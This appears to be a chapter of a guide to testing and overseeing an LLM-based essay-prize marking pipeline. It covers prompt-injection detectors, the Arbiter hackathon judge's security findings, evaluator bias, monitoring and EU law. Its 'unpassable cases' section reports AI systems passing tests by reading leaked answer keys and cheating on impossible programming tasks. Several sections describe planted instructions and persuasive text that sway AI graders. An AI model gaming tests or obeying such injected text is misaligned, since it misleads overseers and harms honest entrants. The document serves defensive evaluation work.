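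*AutoSec-RAN* (2026) uses a language model to mark answers about mobile network security. If the model's reply is unreadable, the program asks again up to three times, then records a failure and leaves the answer out of the average instead of entering a default score. This is sensible, but a test report should give the number of omitted answers beside the average. If the prize's evaluator returned unreadable replies for the 200 hardest essays in 1,000, its agreement with human markers on the other 800 would make it look more reliable than it is.

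### How many test cases a claim needs

If the reviewer misses none of 100 independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 3% at 95% confidence. This follows from the formula given earlier for tests that find no errors, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with n = 100. Turned round, the formula gives the number of cases needed to support a claim that the miss rate is at most p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

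A single miss raises the number considerably:

| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1% needs 2,995 cases without a miss. The organisers should choose the number of cases before they start, because the confidence level would no longer hold if they kept adding cases until the result looked good enough.

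Estimates based on many errors are also uncertain. If the reviewer misses ten of 100 test attacks, its true miss rate could be from about 5% to 18%. If it flags 20 of 1,000 honest essays, its true false alarm rate could be from about 1.2% to 3.1%. In the contest, that would mean holding about 120 to 300 honest entries.

The cases also have to be independent, so a hundred rewordings of the same planted instruction count for little more than one.

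### Why public test sets flatter reviewers

Many operators will start with a public collection of attacks, because writing hundreds of their own takes time. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) explain why results from these collections tend to look too good. The three work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which runs a reviewer for public service chatbots.

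They point out that the attacks in common collections are old and repetitive, so many detectors have already learned to recognise them. The honest examples are often greetings or simple factual questions, which almost any detector passes. A reviewer that only looks for a few suspicious words can therefore score well, then miss new attacks and flag legitimate instructions in real use. Collections from hacking games have another weakness, because the players were trying to make a model produce a set phrase rather than do realistic harm.

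Le and colleagues built a private set of 929 prompts: 770 honest prompts from real chatbot traffic, including some that sound like attacks, and 159 attacks that an automated tool developed against the chatbots. The table shows six of the reviewers they tested. The last four are language models, and the last three used the team's own prompt. The counts of flagged honest prompts are calculated from the published rates.

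| Reviewer | Attacks caught, of 159 | Honest prompts flagged, of 770 | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 25 | 37 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | 63 | 133 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 138 | 30 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 146 | 37 | 2.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 125 | 3 | 4.04 |

The small classifiers did poorly on realistic prompts, while the language models did much better but took longer. The comparison probably favours the language models somewhat, since the same team wrote the language models' prompt and chose the test cases. None of the cases was an essay, so the prize's organisers would still need to run their own test.

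Le and colleagues also report the share of flags that are correct, but that figure depends on how common attacks are. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it was 82% on a test set with 17% attacks. At the essay prize's attack rate of 1%, it would be 18%.

The published rates for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails imply that it caught 59 attacks and flagged 767 of the 770 honest prompts, which would make any chatbot behind it unusable. Someone may have accidentally swapped "attack" and "honest" when recording its answers, in which case it caught 100 attacks and raised three false alarms. This is only a guess, but a few test cases with obvious answers would reveal such a mistake immediately.

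Testing a detector on new prompts can overstate how well it works if they come from the same collections as its training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts. The usual test holds back some prompts from every collection. On that test, one detector scored an attack higher than an honest prompt in 99.6% of pairs. Fomin then left out one collection at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. The figure fell to 91.2%, which means the detector ranked about 22 times as many pairs wrongly. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

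The likely reason is that detectors partly learn to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five contained only honest prompts, so for those collections, identifying the source was enough to label the prompt correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. The same problem could arise if the prize's honest test essays came from last year's entrants and staff wrote all the manipulated ones. Planting instructions in copies of real essays, and keeping the originals in the test, avoids this.

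*Confidently Wrong* describes an evaluation that removes duplicates across collections, tests on a collection left out of training, and fixes a low false alarm rate before comparing misses.

None of these precautions covers attackers who study the defence. Fomin cites work by Nasr and others in which twelve published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, though they had done far better against fixed attacks. A vendor's figure from a fixed test is therefore closer to a best case than to the result an operator should expect against a determined attacker. Shire and Kim add that makers of detectors often report results on private test sets, so nobody else can check them. A buyer should ask whether the testers knew the defence, how many attempts they had, and how many honest submissions the product flagged at the same setting.

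### Arbiter, a judge built for a hackathon

Arbiter is an AI judge built for NEBULA:FOG 2026, a security hackathon where teams had 24 hours to build something and then demonstrated it live. According to Starlog's *Building an Adversarially Hardened AI Judge with Dual-LLM Privilege Separation*, the organisers expected participants to try to manipulate the judge.

The design is much like the essay prize's pipeline. One model watches the video, listens to the speech, and writes observations and a transcript. A screening stage looks for planted instructions in this text and in any writing visible on screen, then drops the entries it flags. Other models receive what remains. Three score the demonstration separately, with ordinary Python code doing the arithmetic, and others write a spoken commentary and answer questions.

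Arbiter's *Prompt Injection Security Assessment* (2026) rates the separation of models and the scoring in code as strong, and lists nine findings:

| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical (2) | Flagged text goes into the prompts of later models; the commentary model has instructions to respond to it |
| High (3) | Team names reach the commentary model unchecked; flagged text also reaches a model that writes jokes about attacks; if the video model's session is missing, screening runs on empty input without a warning |
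| Medium (4) | The patterns miss encoded text; the check for writing on screen stops working if a program is missing; honest remarks disappear; models' explanations go to the audience screen unchecked |

Both critical findings concern text that the screening had already caught. The designers wanted the judge to mock attackers on stage, so the program passed the attacker's words to the commentary model, which no later component checked. The scoring models did not receive these words, so the commentary was more at risk than the scores. The assessment recommends giving the commentary model a fixed description of the event, or using a prewritten joke, and estimates the change would take two hours.

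The silent failures matter just as much to an operator. When the check for writing on screen stopped working, it reported no attacks, just as it would for an honest team. Only a log entry at start-up recorded the fault. A test that removed each program in turn would have found the fault before the event.

The dropped remarks were false alarms. A presenter who told the audience what the team's product would let them do "from now on" could trigger a pattern meant to catch attacks. The program then deleted the remark, and the team lost credit for it without knowing. When an entry is held instead, the entrant at least has a decision to appeal.

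According to Arbiter's project page, three AI agents did the security testing after the event, so the assessment isn't an outside audit. It also gives no success rate for any attack. Its summary has some counting errors. It divides 12 categories of attack into groups of five, four and four, which add up to 13, and it reports six strong controls although the table rates three as strong and three as good. The faults it describes are specific enough for a programmer to check against the code on GitHub. Starlog reports that version 1.1.0 fixed eleven findings, but the assessment of version 1.0.0 lists nine.

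The published results suggest a more basic problem. On NEBULA:FOG's scoreboard, the top two teams have identical scores on all three main criteria and the same total, 8.3 out of 10. The explanations praise both systems in detail, but the notes from a later comparison of the teams record a "complete absence of observable content" for the winner and much the same for the runner-up. Either the program lost the observations after scoring, or the scoring models described demonstrations they had no information about. The screening fault with empty input could have caused the second problem, though neither page makes that connection.

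The notes are also inconsistent about zero detected injection attempts, which count as a sign of security awareness for the winning team but as evidence that the sixth-placed team's detection software didn't work. The zero was probably Arbiter's own count of attacks against itself, in which case it was irrelevant to both teams. In the essay prize, the evaluator should likewise not receive the reviewer's records.

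### Records that allow a recount

Once the contest is open, the organisers need to be able to reconstruct any score. For each essay, the program should store:

- the exact text that the evaluator read
- the reviewer's verdict and reason code
- the evaluator's complete reply
- the points from the checks without a model
- the versions of the models, prompts, rules and thresholds
- the total, and any cap or error that affected it

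The program needs to store the evaluator's replies, because rerunning the evaluator may not reproduce them. Le and colleagues found that a model could give different verdicts on the same input even at a setting meant to remove randomness. The referee is deterministic, so the program can recompute every total from the stored replies each night. If a recomputed total differs from the original, someone has changed the code or the data.

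Arbiter's scoreboard shows why the stored record has to be complete. The top total of 8.3 is higher than each of the three main criterion scores (7.9, 7.0 and 7.5), so it cannot be a weighted average of them. A bonus presumably explains the difference, but a team would need the bonus rule and the amount to check its result.

Recomputing a total doesn't show whether the findings were right, so staff also need evidence they can compare with the submission. Devfolio's *How we built an AI hackathon judge while preserving human taste* describes a system that checked each claim in a team's pitch against its code and left an audit for people to read, while a human panel still chose the winners. In one example, a team claimed to keep its customers' data separate, but the audit identified the files that bypassed this protection.

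### Alerts

The cascade is expected to flag 288 of 10,000 essays, or about 14 in every batch of 500. With only chance variation, a batch will usually have between 4 and 25 flags, so the program can alert staff when the number is above or below that range. A run of 300 essays without a flag is also a good reason to check the reviewer, because a working reviewer would produce one in only about 4% of contests of this size. A run of 100 is little evidence of a fault, since about 15 such runs would occur by chance over the whole contest.

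Small batches can't reveal gradual changes. If the share of manipulated essays doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of flags per batch would rise only from 14 to 19. Over 10,000 essays it would rise from 288 to 376, a far larger increase than chance would explain. The program should therefore track flags in both the latest batch and the running total.

It should do the same for scores. Useful warning signs include a sudden change in the average, a cluster of identical results, more full marks than in the tests, and a rise in quotations that fail the referee's check. An alert for identical criterion scores would have flagged Arbiter's top two teams. It would also have flagged two pairs near the bottom of the scoreboard, whose scores may match simply because little worked.

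These alerts are better at detecting faults than individual cheats. Eight manipulated essays that gain 42 points each would raise the average of 9,712 essays by 0.03 points. That change is too small to notice on a chart, so staff still need to read the essays at the top of the ranking.

The organisers can also add a few test entries with known outcomes to the live contest. If the reviewer suddenly misses all the planted instructions in them, something has changed. The organisers must keep these entries out of the ranking. NEBULA:FOG's scoreboard lists an entry called "Test" in last place, which may be a leftover test entry or a team's name.

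### Cases that nobody should pass

A perfect score can mean that the system had access to the answers. Wahi's contract-reviewing system scored 100% with access to stored answers and 68.1% without it. On six sets of cases, all runs with access scored 100%, while runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A mistake in the test set exposed the cheating. The answer key for one case required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation of the contract rules. No honest reading could lead to that answer, but the systems that had found the key gave it. Wahi now plants one such case in each set, and a pass triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used the same idea to measure cheating on programming tasks. GPT-5, since superseded, passed 54% of the tasks in one set, although an honest attempt could not have passed any.

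The essay prize's isolated evaluator cannot search for files, but answers can still leak to it. A programmer might include the expected marks in the prompt by mistake, or the model's training data might contain old essays with their published marks. To detect such leaks, the organisers could take a test essay with ten clear findings and reverse all ten in the answer key. An evaluator working only from the essay would almost never match that key. Reversing just one finding would be a poor test, because an evaluator that is wrong 5% of the time would match the reversed finding by accident in one run out of 20.

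The unpassable case should not count towards the evaluator's accuracy, and nobody should use it to improve the prompt, since any change that made the evaluator pass it would make the evaluator worse. Wahi acknowledges that a system could deliberately fail the case to avoid detection. The case could also miss a partial leak, because its answer might not be among those leaked.

### Testing again after every change

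Organisers should repeat the tests whenever they change a model, a prompt, a threshold or the program that extracts text. In GovTech's comparison, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.1 under the same prompt cut false alarms from 37 to 3 but raised misses from 13 to 34. An operator who checked only false alarms would have considered this a clear improvement.

Retraining a detector can be just as disruptive, because a threshold chosen for the old version may be useless for the new one. When Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

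Measuring the effect of a new evaluator requires keeping everything else the same. *AutoSec-RAN* had two further models judge the same answers, with the reference answers, prompt structure and score weights unchanged. The prize could likewise give an old and a new reviewer the same essays and compare their results essay by essay. For example, the old reviewer might catch 90 of 100 manipulated essays and the new one 93. If the new reviewer catches eight that the old one missed but misses five that the old one caught, the difference could easily be due to chance, though the five new misses are still worth reading.

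A test set loses its value if the organisers keep adjusting the system until it passes. Wahi tuned a code-rating judge on a small set until it matched 80% of the reference ratings, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 program directories. The organisers should set some essays aside and use them only for the final check before a change goes live. They should set aside enough that one essay has little effect on the result. In most of Wahi's sets, the held-back part had only four to eight cases, so a single case changed the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

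A full retest with 299 manipulated and 1,000 honest essays needs at most 1,299 evaluator calls, about 13% of the number in the contest itself. The organisers can afford that between contests, but if they change the model during one, entrants marked before and after the change will face different evaluators. They should fix the exact model version before the contest opens and ask the provider how long it will remain available. If they have to replace it halfway through, they should mark all the essays again with the new one.

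## Deciding what the pipeline may decide alone

A pipeline can pass every test and still give an essay the wrong score. If the evaluator scores a polished essay with a weak argument too highly, there is no command for the reviewer to flag or broken rule for the referee to reject. An honest essay that argues well but in an unusual order can also lose points because the evaluator overlooks part of the argument.

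The polished essay is content manipulation if its writer chose the style to sway the evaluator, and otherwise an evaluator's mistake. The program can't distinguish these cases, and the score is wrong in both. The organisers must therefore measure how often their evaluator errs and in which direction, then decide which results the pipeline may release without a person's approval.

### Length, position, tone and citations

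Early LLM evaluators often favoured long answers, or whichever answer came first. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether this is still true. They gave 15 evaluators pairs of answers, one better than the other, and changed something that should not affect the verdict. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same pair twice.

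Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 extra verdicts in 100 for five LLMs from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two from 2024. Padding has become a disadvantage, as all five newer LLMs sometimes changed their verdict away from the better answer once it was padded.

Tone and citations still affected the evaluators' accuracy. Eight of the 15 evaluators were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The 2026 LLMs cost about 37 times as much, so typed decision models are attractive for large jobs such as marking 10,000 essays. But when the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. On another set of questions, an invented citation in the better answer cut accuracy from 66% to 41%. The 2026 LLMs had both weaknesses too.

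Some of this may be sound judgement, since the language model that wrote the emotional versions may have made them less clear, and some of the invented citations were implausible. The tests also compared pairs of answers, so they don't show how much a single essay's score would change. But an entrant who writes angrily about a flood in her own street could plausibly lose points for the anger. A second evaluator might not correct this, because the typed models and the LLMs tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

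The effect of length depends on the model, so an operator has to test the evaluator it uses. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and length hardly affected GPT-4o's judgements. *Measuring What Matters – or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that repeating a whole answer slightly lowered its score in one automated marking system, while other kinds of filler made almost no difference.

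An evaluator can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 evaluators and found that Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though it gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated. The essay prize avoids position bias by scoring one essay per call.

Persuasive text can raise a score even if it contains no command to the evaluator. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect maths solutions and had 14 models mark them out of 5. The strongest technique appealed to the marker's own earlier judgements. In one set of problems, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average mark by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. Warning the models in the prompt helped only partly. The models are now old, and even 3.88 was a generous mark for solutions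 that all contained errors. A reviewer could flag sentences that flatter the marker, but would have little reason to flag a claim that an expert had checked the solution.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models that apply the rules of a role-playing game (*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*). Plausible-sounding reasons sometimes led the models to waive a required dice roll, and nearly all their errors favoured the player.

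Honest caution may lower an entrant's score. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) cites work by Lee and others in which phrases expressing how certain a writer is could lower an answer's rating without changing its correctness. The essay prize rewards entrants for admitting a limit of their argument, so the organisers should check that the admission doesn't lower their scores on other criteria.

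### Harsh and lenient evaluators

An evaluator can rank essays reasonably well and still mark nearly all of them too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Average marks ranged from 189 points below the human marks for the harshest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 30 points above them for the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B.

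Correlation, a common measure of an evaluator's quality, would not have revealed this 219-point gap, because all 12 models correlated similarly with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56). On four sets of English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained markers differed by about 1%.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) also found that open-weight models marked more harshly than people, especially on grammar. But models can be too generous on other tasks, as Llama 3.3 70B was with the NeurIPS papers.

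Taking 189 points from every essay would not affect the prize, because the ranking would stay the same, but it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed essays that people had passed, and these made up 56% of all essays. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate the average difference between the model's marks and the human marks, and corrected for it. This cut wrong fails to 10% of essays but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

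The human marks came from practice websites and contain errors, which may account for some of the 26%. Even so, Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models should make pass-or-fail decisions alone. Asking a model several times makes its mark more stable but does not remove the bias.

Uneven harshness can change a ranking. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. If an evaluator compresses the top of the scale, the best essays get similar marks and small errors decide which one ranks first.

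### When entrants learn what the evaluator rewards

Entrants who see their scores and can try again will benefit from these errors. In Sunkavalli's study, marks for the same essay varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 43 points. If that variation follows a normal distribution, an entrant who submits the same essay several times and keeps the best mark can expect to gain about 24 points with two attempts and about 67 with ten.

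The program can give identical text the same score every time by storing each score and reusing it, but an entrant could get round that by changing a comma. The program should also use the model's least random setting, because the randomness setting accounted for 38 to 100% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

Entrants who revise their essays between attempts can learn which wording the evaluator rewards, as Wahi's optimiser did. The essay prize gives scores only at the end, so entrants would do most of this learning between contests, by imitating the winning essays. They could do this without intending to manipulate the evaluator. It is an open question how quickly human entrants would drift toward the rewarded wording.

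A fixed rubric can encourage drift even when people do the marking. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three Korean language and literature students score six student essays and 24 essays by language models. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more on a 100-point rubric and always received full marks for spelling. The students' essays did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural phrasing, but the three scorers agreed only weakly on these criteria. The study is very small, but it suggests that entrants who use language models could gain points on the easy criteria without writing more original essays.

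Hiding the criteria gives limited protection, because entrants can infer a lot from the winning essays. It also leaves honest entrants guessing what the prize is for. A reasonable compromise is to publish the broad criteria, such as evidence and fairness to objections, and keep the exact questions secret until the results are out.

Rotating the questions makes knowledge of past contests less useful. If the organisers write 30 questions and draw ten at random for each contest, an entrant who prepares for last year's ten will see only 3.3 of them again on average. Rotating the evaluator is riskier, since replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the marks for the same essays by 133 points. The organisers should avoid comparing scores from before and after such a change.

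To detect drift, people need to mark a random sample of essays each year without seeing the evaluator's scores. If the evaluator's average rises relative to theirs, the organisers can have the evaluator mark a fixed set of old essays again. If the old essays get the same scores as before, the model probably hasn't changed, and entrants have likely learned to write what it rewards.

Twenty old essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes in Sunkavalli's study, but detecting the smallest took about 100. Detecting drift among entrants takes larger samples because the essays are different each year. If the evaluator's score typically differs from a person's by 16 points out of 100, as it did after Sunkavalli's correction, two yearly samples of 100 essays would reliably reveal a change of about six points. Kucia and colleagues found that a few essays are often enough to detect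 bias in grammar marks, but detecting it in marks for content and organisation usually takes many more.

### Setting the pipeline's authority

For each kind of result, an operator should ask:

1. What does a wrong acceptance cost, and who bears the cost?
2. What does a wrong rejection cost, and who bears the cost?
3. Can someone reverse the result, and will the sender learn of it in time?
4. Can code check the criterion?
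5. How often do competent people disagree about it?

If code can check a criterion, the evaluator should not decide it. For other criteria, human disagreement limits what any test of the evaluator can show. If people disagree about what makes an essay original, for example, there is no agreed answer to test the evaluator against. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the highest chance-corrected agreement with reference labels was 0.875 out of 1 on questions with objectively correct answers and 0.511 on questions of preference.

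This is arguably a reason to use a model, since it would at least apply one standard to everyone. Sunkavalli's results offer some support. On one of the four sets of English essays, the best model came closer to the human marks than two trained markers came to each other, but it did worse on the other three. A single model also repeats the same bias across all 10,000 essays, whereas a harsh human marker affects only the essays they mark.

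The costs determine how certain the pipeline has to be. Let q be the share of submissions with a particular score that people would accept. Let A be the cost of a wrong acceptance, R the cost of a wrong rejection and H the cost of having a person decide. Accepting all these submissions automatically costs (1 − q) × A per submission on average, and rejecting them costs q × R. If the person's decision is always right, the pipeline should

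accept alone if q > 1 − H/A

reject alone if q < H/R

and otherwise leave the decision to a person. If both conditions hold, it should choose the cheaper option. Suppose a person's decision costs €5, a wrong acceptance €50 and a wrong rejection €500. The pipeline may then accept submissions if people would accept more than 90% of those with the same score, and reject them if people would accept fewer than 1%.

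The operator should estimate q from submissions that people have judged, because the model's own confidence is a less reliable guide. Sending uncertain cases to a person still helps. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. However, a change of tone, or a citation in the better answer, overturned even confident verdicts.

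Being able to reverse a result lowers A or R only if someone notices the error. An applicant who receives no reason for a rejection has little basis for an appeal.

### A quiz, a prize and a hiring screen

The same questions give different answers for three common uses:

| | Practice quiz | Essay prize | Hiring screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptance | A student believes a wrong answer | A weaker essay wins | An unsuitable applicant gets an interview |
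| Wrong rejection | A student rereads a page | A good essay loses | A suitable applicant loses the chance of a job |
| Reversible? | Yes, at once | Until the results are out | Seldom, because nobody notices |
| What code can check | Most answers | Length, sources, quotations | Licences, dates, missing documents |
| Human disagreement | Rare | Common | Common |
| The pipeline may | Decide | Draw up a long shortlist | Sort applications and point to evidence |

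The quiz can run without supervision because either error matters far less than the time a person would spend supervising it. It should show the correct answer beside the mark so students can spot mistakes themselves. If the marks begin to count towards a grade, errors matter more and the organisers have to answer the questions again.

The essay prize can use the evaluator to draw up a shortlist, but people should choose the winners. The evaluator marks 9,712 essays, and the table below estimates how many of the 20 that people would rank highest would be on the shortlist. It assumes that marks are normally distributed. A correlation of 0.5 between the evaluator's marks and people's is typical of the Brazilian results, and 0.7 is about the best that any model achieved on the English essays.

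| Essays on the shortlist | Best 20 included, correlation 0.5 | Best 20 included, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 6 |
| 500 | 10 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 18 |

Staff who check only the top 50 can stop an undeserving essay from winning, but at least 14 of the best 20 will never reach them. Reading 1,000 essays at ten minutes each would take 167 hours. If the organisers can't spare that time, they should at least tell entrants that a model draws up the shortlist.

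For the hiring screen, the costs of €50 and €500 are plausible if the employer counts the applicant's loss as well as its own. The pipeline could then reject applicants without human review only if fewer than 1% of those with the same score deserved an interview. To support the claim that this condition holds, people would have to read 299 such applications without finding a wrong rejection.

A person should decide who is invited to interview, not only who is rejected. If there are 50 interviews for 1,000 applicants, every invitation uses up a place, and a low rank amounts to a rejection. The person should therefore also read a random sample of the applications that the evaluator ranked low. It helps to hide the evaluator's score until the person has formed an opinion.

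### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

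Having someone formally approve the program's result may not be enough. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A hiring score could count as a decision for the same reason, even if a recruiter sends the rejection. Automatically rejecting every flagged application raises the same problem before the evaluator has read the application. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an operator should check the text in force.

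The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. In employment, these include systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and in education, systems that decide on admissions or evaluate what students have learned. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates. The postponement does not affect Article 22.

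Under the AI Act, the company that develops a hiring screen will have to manage the screen's risks, document how it works, and provide for logging, human oversight and resistance to manipulation. Employers who use the screen will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. If its output leads to a decision that significantly affects an applicant, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the screen's role.

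A practice quiz may also be high-risk if a school uses the results to steer a student's learning, though an app for private study probably is not. The essay prize probably falls outside the high-risk categories unless a school or university uses it for grades or admission. Article 22 could still apply if the prize were, for example, a scholarship that pays for a degree.

### Who gets the false alarms

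The reviewer's false alarm rate of 2% is an average, and the rate may be much higher for some groups of entrants. No published study appears to compare how often prompt injection detectors wrongly flag different groups of users, for example by first language or disability.

Large differences are plausible because false-alarm rates depend strongly on the kind of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless e-mails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in two tests of AI agents. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite detector flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three.

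Some false alarms are more likely to affect particular groups. Persian spelling uses an invisible character, so a rule against invisible characters could flag an essay that quotes Persian correctly. Documents prepared for blind readers often contain picture descriptions that software may extract even though they are not visible on the page. Nobody seems to have measured how often either causes a false alarm.

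The evaluator needs a similar check. Lukassen and colleagues added notes to answers saying that the author belonged to one of six groups, such as women or refugees. These notes changed no more verdicts than a note saying the author was a software engineer. The researchers warn that this does not show the evaluators are fair, because real texts reveal identity through names, dialect and topic rather than labels.

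The prize's organisers could ask entrants for their first language, store the answers separately from the essays and compare false alarm rates between groups. In a group of 500 honest entrants, a 2% rate would produce ten false alarms on average, so 20 would be strong evidence that the group's rate is higher. In a group of 100, a 2% rate would produce two on average, but it would produce four or more about 14% of the time by chance. For small groups, the organisers should collect more honest essays by similar writers and run them through the reviewer before the contest opens.
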